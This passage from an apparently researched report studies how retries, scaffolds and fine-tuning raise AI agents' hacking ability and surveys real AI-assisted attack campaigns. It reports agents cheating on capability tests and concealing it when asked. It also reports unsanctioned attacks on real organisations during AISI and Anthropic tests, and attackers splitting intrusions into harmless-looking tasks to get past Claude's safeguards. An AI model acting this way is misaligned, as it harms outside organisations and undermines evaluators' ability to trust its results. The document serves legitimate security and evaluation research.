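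Training added fewer points on harder challenges, but it may have helped just as much there, because a model that starts near zero can improve a lot without gaining many points. With CTF-Dojo, the 14B model gained 11.0 points on InterCode by going from 55 solved challenges to 65, an increase of less than a fifth. It gained only 3.1 points on NYU CTF, but its solved challenges more than doubled, from 5 to 11. Cyber-Zero suggests a different reason for smaller gains, which is that complex challenges need reasoning that synthetic records capture poorly. The best trained model still failed 86% of the NYU challenges, which matters more to an attacker than how much training helped.

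More records helped, up to a point. The 32B model's score rose almost linearly as the number of CTF-Dojo records grew from zero to 486. That trend can't continue for long, because at the same rate Cyber-Zero's 9,464 records would add 193 percentage points. They added only 1.5 points more than CTF-Dojo's for this model, though they were also a different kind of record. The 14B model scored slightly worse with 100 CTF-Dojo records than with none (19.8% against 20.1%), which makes the weak result from 33 records in the Princeton study less surprising.

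Training reduced the value of retries for one of the Princeton models, but not for the Cyber-Zero models. Zhuo and colleagues gave the 8B and 14B models up to five attempts per challenge, and the trained versions stayed ahead of the untrained ones throughout. On NYU CTF, for example, the trained 14B model solved 9.6% of challenges with two attempts, while the untrained one solved 3.0%. Five attempts may be too few to show whether training made the models' attempts less varied.

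### Successes kept and failures discarded

CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero both kept only the runs that ended with the right flag. The models that produced CTF-Dojo's runs solved 274 of its 658 challenges at least once, so the other 384 contributed nothing to the training. Those were probably the harder ones, from which a better agent would have had the most to learn.

Discarding failed runs leaves some mistakes in the training data, because a successful run can include a wrong turn and the agent's recovery from it. The Cyber-Zero records include many such recoveries. A model trained on them can learn how to recover, but only from mistakes that the agent overcame, because the data excludes dead ends that used up a whole run.

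The closest evidence on the value of failures comes from outside hacking. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on other agents' attempts at ordinary command-line tasks, then tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The 32B version scored between 3% and 4% before this training and 16.1% after training on 2,500 failed runs by the model DeepSeek-V3.2, so it learned something from the failures. When trained instead on 8,100 successful runs by the same model, it scored 20.6%. The 8B version benefited much less from failures, scoring 3.5% after training on them and 10.5% after training on successes.

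These numbers don't show how useful a failed run is compared with a successful one, because there were over three times as many successes and the two sets came from different tasks. They also don't show whether failures would help if added to a set of successes. Mistakes within successful runs did not seem to help. Yang and colleagues compared training on different successful runs from the same difficult tasks, and a 32B model trained on the longest runs, which contained more errors, scored slightly lower than one trained on the shortest (12.7% against 13.9%).

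Some hacking studies use reinforcement learning, which draws on failures because the model receives a lower reward when an attempt fails. But the model also makes new attempts during training, so its improvement can't be credited to the failures. No published result appears to isolate the value of training a hacking agent on failed attempts.

### Why results differ for stronger models

OpenAI tested how much fine-tuning could improve the hacking ability of a stronger open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, before releasing it in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They used OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods to train the model on 264 CTF challenges.

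The trained model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. Without hints, neither it nor the original model completed any of the five simulated networks. Separate training on a stronger model's successful runs brought no improvement. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the model stayed below OpenAI's "High" threshold for hacking ability even after this training.

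In most of the remaining failures, the model misjudged how long commands would take, misused its tools or gave up too early on promising approaches. These mistakes reflected weak general skills and had little to do with hacking knowledge. The model had already received extensive training in those skills before the experiment, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that extra practice on CTFs added little.

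A year later, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with an even larger model. In *CyberFactory*, they trained a 397-billion-weight version of Qwen 3.5 on verified successes and tested it on CyberGym, where an agent has to reproduce a known flaw in real software from a written description. After training, the model's single-attempt success rate rose from 29.6% to 58.1%. Two larger open-weight models, Kimi K2.7 and GLM-5.2, reached 51.7% and 43.3% with the same scaffold and one-hour limit.

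The difference between the two results probably comes partly from how closely the training matched the test. *CyberFactory* trained its model mostly on the kind of task in CyberGym, and drew on the same two public collections of software flaws as the benchmark. OpenAI trained its model on easier competitions and tested it on harder ones that covered many skills. The doubled score on CyberGym is therefore strong evidence that training can improve one important skill, but weaker evidence that it can improve a model's ability to carry out whole attacks. The scaffold also contributed. The trained model solved 58.1% of tasks when the scaffold shortened the model's working text as it filled up, and 52.1% when the scaffold kept all of it.

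A third study, *Mastermind* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026), separates the effect of training from that of retries on CyberGym. It left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 unchanged and trained a much smaller model to plan GPT-5.5's attempts. On 200 tasks that the planner had not seen in training, GPT-5.5 achieved the following success rates.

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 23.5% |
| Eight independent attempts | 63.0% |
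| Up to eight attempts, each informed by the earlier ones | 77.0% |
| The same, with the trained planner | 84.5% |

Plain retries accounted for 39.5 of the 61 points gained, information about earlier attempts for 14, and the trained planner for 7.5. But the planner was added last, when only 46 tasks remained unsolved, and it cut that number by a third. In this experiment, an attacker who could retry would have got most of the gain without training anything.

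### Reasons to give training weight

An attacker pays for training once and can use the result in every later attack. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with only 4 billion weights solely to gain full control of a Linux machine from an ordinary user account. The trained model succeeded within 20 rounds in 93.3% of 120 test runs, compared with 40.8% for the original. The computing for the final version cost about $121.

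After training, each success cost about a fifth of a cent, compared with almost 18 cents for Claude Opus 4.7, which succeeded every time. At those prices, training pays for itself after about 700 successes. The $121 training cost leaves out the researchers' work and the versions they tried along the way, so a team starting from nothing would need more successes to break even.

An attacker can still benefit from training after replacing the model that carries out the attack. The planner that Du and colleagues trained also raised the success rate of GPT-5.4 mini from 45% to 60% and that of the open-weight GLM 5.1 from 58.5% to 71%. Training can therefore improve attacks by closed models, whose weights the attacker cannot change. An attacker could also keep such a planner and pair it with each new model.

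A better first attempt matters most when an attacker has only one chance at a target. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of professional-level challenges. They thought a well-funded attacker could make that many attempts against a private copy of some software, but that needing so many would deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system. The gains from CTF-Dojo, Cyber-Zero and *CyberFactory* are all in single-attempt performance.

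A trained model may also need fewer actions. When Normann and colleagues counted only successes within the first five rounds, their small model beat Claude Opus 4.7 by 78.3% to 66.7%. Fewer actions give a defender fewer chances to notice an intruder, but these tests had no defenders, and a short attack can still be easy to detect.

Training is also hard for outsiders to see because it happens entirely on the attacker's own machines. Repeated attempts can leave traces on the target, even when the attacker uses an open-weight model and no provider can see them. If the attacker uses a privately trained planner to direct a closed model, the provider can still see the instructions and commands that pass through its servers.

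Evaluators can miss the improvement too, because they normally test a model as its developer released it. AISI says it made no special effort to optimise the open-weight models it tested and that it probably underestimated them slightly. *CyberFactory* suggests the underestimate could be large on some skills.

### Cost, data and narrow transfer

The cost of computing is a weak reason to dismiss training as a danger, at least for small models and narrow skills. Lack of expertise is probably a bigger obstacle, and published work reduces it. In both of their studies, Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that their work may make it easier for others to train capable hacking agents.

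Suitable training data is hard to get because successful records come mainly from tasks with a clear verifier and a target that can be reset, such as competition challenges and known software flaws. Wallace and colleagues' data covered cryptography challenges well but included no real attacks on previously unknown flaws. Stealth has no verifier, so training on runs that captured a flag does not favor stealthier behavior.

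The improvement may not carry over to different kinds of target. In the tests by Normann and colleagues, 10 of the 12 scenarios involved types of weakness that the small model had practised, with different details, and it solved all 10 in every run. The researchers had left one other type out of the training, and on that type the model succeeded in only 2 of 10 runs. Gemma 4 31B, a larger open-weight model with no such training, succeeded in all 10.

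With longer training, success on new scenarios eventually fell in every version that Normann and colleagues tried, while success on the practice scenarios stayed high. Narrow training can also damage skills that a model already has. Zhuo and colleagues found that a 32B model that another team had fine-tuned for software engineering solved 12.7% of the CTF challenges, compared with 23.2% for the general model it came from.

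For some attackers, a stronger model makes the training unnecessary. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, succeeded in 99.2% of the Linux runs without this training, at about half a cent per success. The trained model saves so little per success by comparison that it would take about 47,000 successes to recover the $121. Its remaining advantage is its size. It takes up 8 GB and runs on one consumer graphics card, while DeepSeek V4 Flash takes up about 160 GB. An attacker who wants to keep everything on a single ordinary machine may still prefer to train.

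### Waiting for a better open model

An attacker can also get a better agent by waiting for someone to release a better model. For small models, the CTF-Dojo results suggest that training works better than waiting for the next generation. The table below gives success rates over all 323 challenges for models of similar size.

| Size | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | Qwen3 after CTF-Dojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B or 8B | 10.8% | 13.3% | 18.9% |
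| 14B | 14.9% | 20.1% | 25.7% |
| 32B | 23.2% | 22.0% | 31.9% |

Moving to the newer generation changed the score by −1.2 to 5.2 points, while training added at least 5.6. But this comparison is between models of the same size, and attackers who can run larger models have no reason to limit themselves to that size. In the same tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model from 2024, scored 37.2%, more than any of the trained models.

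The best open-weight models have improved quickly at hacking. In July 2026, AISI found that they performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in the July tests, was about four months behind on separate hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on the simulated networks. AISI considers the second figure less certain because it has fewer simulated networks than tasks.

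If the gap stays that small, an attacker who trains an open-weight model to match today's best closed ones gains at most about half a year, minus the time it takes to collect records and train. But AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released that July, reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, released only a month earlier. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months before Kimi K3, had averaged 16 steps on the same range, which fits AISI's estimate of the gap. The most capable US models were still well ahead, averaging 28.5 steps.

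The difference was larger on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The benchmark gives partial credit for intermediate stages, and Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, which requires running code of the model's choice on the target, while the leading closed models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

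Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a challenge in the company's suite of multi-stage attacks. Every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on that suite at the end of 2025. Kimi K3 also kept track of a long attack and recovered from failed approaches more consistently than GLM-5.2. These abilities are close to the general skills that gpt-oss lacked and that OpenAI's fine-tuning failed to add. None of the fine-tuning studies shows a comparable gain on a multi-step network attack.

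Still, attackers can fine-tune the newest open-weight model as soon as it comes out, so they don't have to choose between training a model and waiting for a better one. AISI ranked GLM-5.2 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking in mid-2026, but the trained Qwen 3.5 scored almost 15 points higher on CyberGym. The size of the best models may limit who can fine-tune them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about seven times as many as the model in *CyberFactory*, and even running it privately takes a lot of hardware.

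Developers are also starting to do some of this training themselves. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes two models that practised cybersecurity tasks during their main reinforcement learning, alongside programming, office work and visual tasks. Their scores on Xiaomi's own hacking benchmark rose steadily during this training. The training cost $2.6 million for the larger model and $0.9 million for the smaller one, far more than most attackers could spend. When developers release the weights of such models, attackers get the benefit for free, and their own fine-tuning may add less.

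## When a captured flag does not show hacking skill

Most studies of retries, scaffolds and training measure success by counting captured flags. A flag proves that the agent obtained the right string, but not how. The agent may have broken into the target as the challenge's designers intended, or it may have found the answer on the internet. A missing flag doesn't always show a lack of skill either, because some challenges are broken and impossible to solve. CTF scores can therefore be too high or too low, and so can the gains that researchers credit to an adaptation mechanism.

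### How often agents cheat

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a CAISI post by Hamin and Edelman, describes two ways an agent can cheat. It can find information that gives away the solution, such as a published walkthrough, or it can satisfy the automatic scoring without doing what the task was meant to test. In at least 4.8% of CAISI's logs for one set of real software flaws, the agent succeeded in the second way, by crashing the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

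AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines cheating as trying to reach a goal through a shortcut that is out of scope or that the rules forbid, whether or not the agent intends to deceive anyone. All five models tried to cheat in some runs, unprompted. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates: 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These figures include failed attempts, so they don't show how many flags came from cheating. They are also lower bounds, because AISI searched the records with a language model that may have missed some cases.

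AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks the details of training matter more. AISI tested five models from two developers, which could easily be too few to reveal a link, but a larger study of 22 models did not find one either. Training seems to make a large difference. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports that, on programming tasks that models could pass only by cheating, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs, while GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its runs.

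AISI says it manually reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results so that cheating does not inflate them. To the best of its knowledge, it has missed no cheating, but it cannot be certain because models often did not admit to cheating when asked or mention it in their written reasoning. The CTF scores that McFadyen and colleagues analysed still count flags captured through unintended shortcuts, which may not have broken any rule.

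Agents with internet access can inflate their scores by looking up answers when no rule forbids it. In the larger study, *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges. Without a rule against cheating, 78 of the 210 captured flags (37.1%) came from runs that involved cheating, usually a web search for the solution. Adding a rule lowered the share to 14.7%, and a sterner warning lowered it to 5.9%. Four of the developers whose models they tested publish evaluations of hacking ability, but none reported checking those results for cheating.

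### Where each flag came from

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) looks for evidence of an attack rather than for broken rules. Its method, CTF-Abacus, uses language models to reconstruct each attempt from its record. It finds where the flag first appeared and checks whether the agent had already carried out an attack on the target. If the flag first appeared in the model's own reasoning, a person decides whether the model worked it out, remembered it or guessed.

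In August 2026 the team reported results for 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges, including those in InterCode and Cybench. The agents recovered 1,056 flags. An executed attack supported 72.9% of these flags, and a reviewer confirmed that the model had worked out another 10.9% by reasoning. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support.

In most of that 16.2% (151 cases), the flag appeared on the target without any demonstrated attack. The model had recalled the flag or found it through a web search in only 17 cases. An agent that reads an unprotected flag has not necessarily broken a rule, and the challenge may be at fault. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that on very easy challenges a real attack can look like a shortcut. When security researchers rechecked 92 attempts without seeing the verdicts, they agreed with 93.5% of the genuine solves and 86.7% of the cases with no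 demonstrated attack.

Counting only flags backed by an executed attack lowered every model's score by 17.4% to 22.6%. These must be percentage points, because 27.1% of the flags lacked such an attack. The size of the drop varied far more by collection than by model. The share of flags with neither kind of support ranged from 8.6% on CTFTiny, a small CTF collection, to 31.0% on Cybench, so Cybench scores should be read with particular caution.

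The percentages from these studies are not comparable, because each counts something different.

| Study | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman | Cybench logs with a success that relied on an online answer | At least 0.3% |
| AISI | Runs with an attempt to cheat, successful or not | 7.8–14.1% |
| Milner and colleagues | Captured flags with no attack and no confirmed reasoning | 16.2% |
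| Kouremetis and colleagues | Captured flags from runs with any cheating, when no rule forbade it | 37.1% |

### When scores are too low

An agent that takes a shortcut may have been able to solve the challenge without it. In tests by Kouremetis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 captured 19 flags when there was no rule against cheating, but only 8 of them in clean runs. With the simple rule, it captured 20, all cleanly. The model therefore demonstrated less skill than its 19 flags suggested, though it could probably have captured that many without cheating. It captured only 14 with the sterner warning, so results from single runs need some caution.

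Across all models, the average rate of clean solves rose from 26.1% without a rule to 36.0% with the simple rule. The original score, including cheating, was 41.5%. Discarding the cheated flags would have lowered that score by about 15 points, although the models could earn most of those points honestly.

The way evaluators score cheating can greatly change a result. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded the cheated runs, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these estimates reliable. If a capability threshold fell between the lowest and highest estimates, the scoring rule would determine whether the model crossed it.

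Broken challenges also lower scores. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) found problems with 26 challenges in the NYU collection, many of which had missing or incomplete files. Failing such a challenge does not show a lack of skill, and more attempts will not help. Scoring software can also miss legitimate solutions that its designers did not expect, as *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) warns about its own benchmark of web attacks.

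### What agents do when a task is blocked

In two attempts that Milner and colleagues describe, the agent could not solve the challenge as intended but kept going and got the flag another way. Claude Opus 4.8 could not connect to its target, so it found a published solution that contained the flag. DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download a necessary file, but it called the challenge well known and produced the right flag without running the file. Ordinary scoring would have credited both agents with hacking.

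More serious cases occurred during tests in the summer of 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a simulated network attack by seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

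In several of the 10 runs, the agent went beyond the intended scope because a mistake in the instructions led it to conclude that it could not succeed otherwise. In others, it did so even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended. The instructions did not specifically forbid going out of scope. The runs are also not independent evidence, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort and later agents reused what an earlier one had left behind.

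In September 2026 Anthropic published its assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during CTFs. The models' instructions had wrongly said that they had no internet access. In three of the incidents, the models turned to outside systems after their assigned task had stalled:

- An internal research model's target shut down automatically partway through the exercise.
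- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked its assigned target for about 1,800 actions without finding the flag.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the test software kept the run going.

In the fourth incident, Mythos 5 committed to its harmful plan within its first 70 actions. It then spent more than 1,300 further actions trying to overcome obstacles to that plan. An agent can persist with a chosen approach like this even when its original task is possible.

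Anthropic's follow-up experiments suggest that persistence depends heavily on whether the model can end the task without penalty. When researchers reran the research model from the point where it discovered that its target was gone and gave it this option, it stopped within four turns every time. Recent activity also mattered. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since reading it. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect".

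In a separate simulation, the only solution to the challenge was outside its stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably higher than in a fixed test, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke such behaviour. The difference between models is therefore more informative than any one rate.

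The incidents show that agents can look for another route after a failure, which Liu, Yu and colleagues rarely saw in earlier models, but not how often this persistence leads to the intended solution. They also show that the test itself can encourage persistence. An attacker who controls the scaffold could remove the option to give up, as Wei and colleagues did.

### How shortcuts affect each mechanism

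A retry loop stops at the first attempt that returns the flag, even if the agent used a shortcut, so part of the gain from retries may come from shortcuts. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance per attempt of honestly solving each of 50 easy challenges. It cannot honestly solve another 50, but has a 2% chance per attempt of finding each of their flags through a shortcut. With one attempt per challenge, it captures about 26 flags, one of them through a shortcut. With twenty attempts, it captures all 50 easy flags and about 17 of the others, since 1 − 0.98²⁰ is 33%. Shortcuts then account for a quarter of its flags and almost 40% of the gain from retries.

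*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports this pattern in programming. The model solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and false successes were more likely on the harder tasks that remained. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics, where human experts rechecked solutions that had passed an automatic check.

Feedback can also encourage cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests for programming tasks so that they contradicted the instructions and a model could pass only by cheating. Letting models submit several times, with feedback on failures, raised their average cheating rate from 33% to 38% and their success rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%. As in Anthropic's experiment, some models cheated less when they had another option. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% when it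 could stop and ask for human help.

Some of the gains in the Princeton results could be false in this way. The agent could not look up answers online, but a remembered or exposed flag would still have counted. For the median model in tests by Milner and colleagues, only 64% of the flags from InterCode came after a genuine attack. It is unknown whether the same share applies to the Princeton agent or changed with retries.

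For in-context learning, a late success in a long run could come from a shortcut that the agent found after legitimate methods failed. But Kouremetis and colleagues found no strong pattern in when cheating began. When no rule prohibited cheating, the median start was 42% of the way through a run. AISI's results with larger token budgets are also less likely than most to include undetected shortcuts, because of its manual reviews.

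A new tool can give an agent shortcuts as well as skill. When Lee and colleagues gave an agent web search, its success rate on the NYU challenges rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, but several of its flags came from published solutions. Human competitors search the web too, usually for techniques and similar cases, so some of the gain may have been legitimate.

Fine-tuning can teach a model to repeat a shortcut in later attempts. Zhuo and colleagues trained their models on runs that ended with the right flag, and Milner and colleagues point out that this check doesn't show how a run reached the flag. If 16% of the 486 CTF-Dojo runs had no demonstrated attack or valid reasoning, about 80 runs would have taught the model something other than the intended skill. Anthropic's tests show that such habits can spread. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flawed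 tasks attacked a simulated outside company in 38% of runs when it could not get the flag honestly. None of the eight ordinary Claude models did so.

### The attacker's point of view

Removing every unintended success from a score could hide real danger. A real attacker will use any route that works, and the victim is no better off if the data was stolen through a weakness that nobody expected. AISI allowed internet access in its summer test because a capable human attacker would have it. Some behaviour that counts as cheating in a test, such as attacking a neighbouring system, is a normal method for real intruders.

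But many shortcuts work only because the target is a test. A company's network has no published solution with the flag at the end, and a model cannot have memorized a secret that was never in its training data. One CVE-Bench task required the agent to make a web application contact a forbidden server. An agent with a fairly weak model consistently passed by contacting the server directly, which would not have helped a real attacker. After Zhu and colleagues closed this and another loophole, agents' success rates fell by up to 32.5%.

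Other shortcuts are useful only for some purposes. Crashing a server may satisfy a saboteur, but it doesn't help a thief who wants the data on it. An agent that reads an exposed secret is a danger to any organisation that leaves secrets exposed, but it has not shown that it could break into one that protects them. A captured flag is relevant to a threat model if the same route could exist on the real target. Retries make an agent more dangerous if they find more such routes, even if its hacking skill has not improved, but not if they only find more published answers.

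## What reports of real attacks show

Records of real attacks show how attackers use agents, which tests of an agent's abilities do not. These records come mainly from AI developers that catch people misusing their models, from security firms and from government agencies. None of these sources could run a controlled comparison, so they can establish that an attacker used a mechanism but not how much it helped.

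In this section, a mechanism counts as shown if investigators describe a particular case in which an attacker used it, suggested if they describe it only in general terms or describe behaviour that would fit it, and absent if the published account does not mention it.

### An espionage campaign run largely by Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

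People chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms. The group's own software then divided each attack into small tasks that each looked harmless on its own, and gave them to several copies of Claude. People approved the main decisions, such as when to move from surveying a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

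Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The company observed the number and timing of requests, which reached several per second at the peak. No person works that fast, so software probably directed most of the work. The exact percentage is less certain because it depends on how one measures work. In Anthropic's two worked examples, people accounted for only about 3–5% of the time, while Anthropic estimates that they contributed 10–20% of the total effort across the campaign.

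Claude also made mistakes that slowed the group down. It often overstated its findings, reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Bad passwords are easier to catch because trying one immediately shows whether it works, but there is no automatic test for whether a stolen document is valuable.

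Anthropic documents the scaffold better than any other mechanism. The group's software kept track of each attack over several days, so Claude could resume where it had stopped. Claude also used what it found on one system to choose its next steps, as any agent must to get through an unfamiliar network. But there is only indirect evidence of correction during a run, because Anthropic does not describe Claude recognising that an approach had failed and replacing it. The evidence of retrying is also indirect. Claude tried stolen passwords on many systems, but Anthropic does not say whether the group returned to organisations where it had failed. Anthropic reports no fine-tuning, and the attackers could hardly have done any, since they did not have Claude's weights.

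Some security researchers doubted that the campaign was as significant as Anthropic claimed. According to Lawfare, one objection was that the group used open-source tools, which defenders should find easier to detect than custom malware. Lawfare argues that the framework was the innovation, whatever tools or model it used. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the group had put significant time and effort into building it. If so, this campaign depended on people who could design a good scaffold.

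A more serious criticism is that Anthropic published little evidence. Its 13-page report does not name the victims or include technical indicators, which are traces of an attack that other defenders could search for in their own records. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm the number of break-ins or how much of the work Claude did. The account still deserves some weight because Anthropic could read the attackers' requests directly.

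### Rebuilding until it works

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and includes indicators for several cases. It also contains the clearest evidence that real attackers let agents improve their work through feedback.

In one case, a Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group had AI agents monitor whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents kept modifying and rebuilding the malware until nothing flagged it. The group then used the new version in live operations. People stepped in mainly to revise the written instructions for these workflows.

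This case involved both informed retries and a scaffold that people kept improving. It also shows that attackers can verify one part of stealth: they can check whether a given product recognises their malware, but not whether a security team has noticed them. Anthropic infers that, "at least in theory", capable attackers could now change their malware faster than defenders can write new detections. It does not report how often rebuilding the malware succeeded or how long it took.

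A second group, of Chinese-speaking operators including two undergraduates, targeted roughly fifty organisations. The group also had agents search for unknown flaws in network equipment and security products. The agents wrote attack code, tested it on copies of the product in the group's lab and revised it until it worked. Anthropic reports that one workflow found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month, and that the group confirmed several in a major security product.

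This is close to the scenario Wei and colleagues imagined, in which an attacker builds a copy of the target to rehearse on. An organisation may allow an intruder only one chance, but if it runs a product that anyone can obtain, the attacker can fail many times in private, and none of those failures would appear in the organisation's logs. The agents also drew on notes that the group kept from earlier work. Retries, correction within a run and stored memory therefore all contributed, but we can't tell from this case how much each one did.

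In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist working alone did something similar on a smaller scale. The hacktivist used Claude to write and debug an attack on common website software, with a test copy of the software to try it on. The attack then worked on at least four websites. Anthropic tracked 42 targets of the campaign and found that the hacktivist had gained internal access to at least 14.

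Attackers can also improve by moving from one victim to the next. A Russian-speaking criminal who wanted access to AI services found one approach that worked and repeated it, with small changes, against about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The attacker applied what he or she learned from one target to the others, even though each might have blocked a second attempt. But persistence did not get the same person access to an unreleased Claude model, despite trying more than a dozen different ways.

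Several of these attackers used stolen API keys, credentials that charge a model's use to someone else's account, and the hacktivist relied entirely on them for a month. Estimates of cost per success count every failed run as an expense to the attacker, but with a stolen key, extra attempts are free until the owner or the provider notices. The attacker's requests also mix with those of a legitimate customer, which probably makes repeated attacks harder for the provider to spot.

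Anthropic infers that small groups can now run campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier, though nobody observed the same groups working without AI. The company also warns against equating autonomy with harm. People still chose most of the targets and decided how to profit from what they stole, and in several of the most serious compromises a person directed every step.

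### How typical these cases are

Anthropic selected the cases in its September report because they were notable and new. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample includes only accounts whose activity was known in enough detail to classify.

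Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. In the sample, 69% used it to develop tools, mainly malware, while only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a network. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers were much less likely to rely on a model for adaptive decisions once they had broken in. The skill that AISI's cyber ranges test was therefore uncommon in the misuse of Claude that Anthropic caught up to early 2026.

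The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. More accounts also asked for help with work inside a network, though better detection by Anthropic may explain part of the increase. The ratings measure how worrying the misuse was, not whether an attack would succeed.

Guru and colleagues expect the scaffold to become the main difference between the most dangerous attackers and the rest. Their main example is the 2025 espionage group, which received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 attack techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more, so the number of techniques cannot explain its score. The scaffold is a plausible explanation, but one group is weak evidence for a general rule. The score also counts how much the model contributed to the harm, so a group that hands whole attacks to Claude will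 tend to score highly.

### Ready-made agents in autumn 2026

In September 2026, Google had not seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets, according to SiliconANGLE. Two months later, Google reported one in the November edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), whose findings Otto (2026) summarises in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. Google's analysts believe the system carried out the first attack in which AI handled every stage of the intrusion without a person. The system, which they call exploit_agent, compared versions of widely used software from before and after a security update to work out which flaw the update fixed. It then wrote an attack and launched it automatically.

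Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, adds that researchers found the system on an exposed server, along with data stolen from victims. Google inferred from comments in the code that the operators spoke Russian, and from the stolen data that they were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. It did not disclose how many organisations they breached. The stolen data proves that break-ins took place, but it is weaker evidence that the agent carried out each one unattended.

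This case clearly shows the scaffold. It also suggests retrying, because such a system can attack any organisation that has not yet installed an update. Neither Otto nor Matthews describes exploit_agent correcting a failed attack. Google's September report came closer to describing this. According to CyberInsider, it described agents that troubleshoot their failures, and one criminal who used several agents to build and launch a large password-theft campaign in under six hours.

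exploit_agent may not have been the first fully autonomous attack system. Anthropic's September report had already described agents that probed and attacked live web applications without human supervision, while Google had reported no such system by then. The two companies may define full autonomy differently, or Anthropic may have seen attacks that Google could not, because they ran on Claude.

Google also observed people generating attacks without using a verifier to test them. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of a 21 October update that fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Most did not work, and AI had probably written many of them.

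The security firm TrendAI examined three other exposed servers, which attackers had used against organisations in Japan. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes how much the role of AI varied:

- In October 2026, one attacker used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source platform that divided the work among 44 agents. It tested for weaknesses at 19 or more organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan.
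- In August and September, people led a 24-day campaign in which a language model helped them plan and develop tools.
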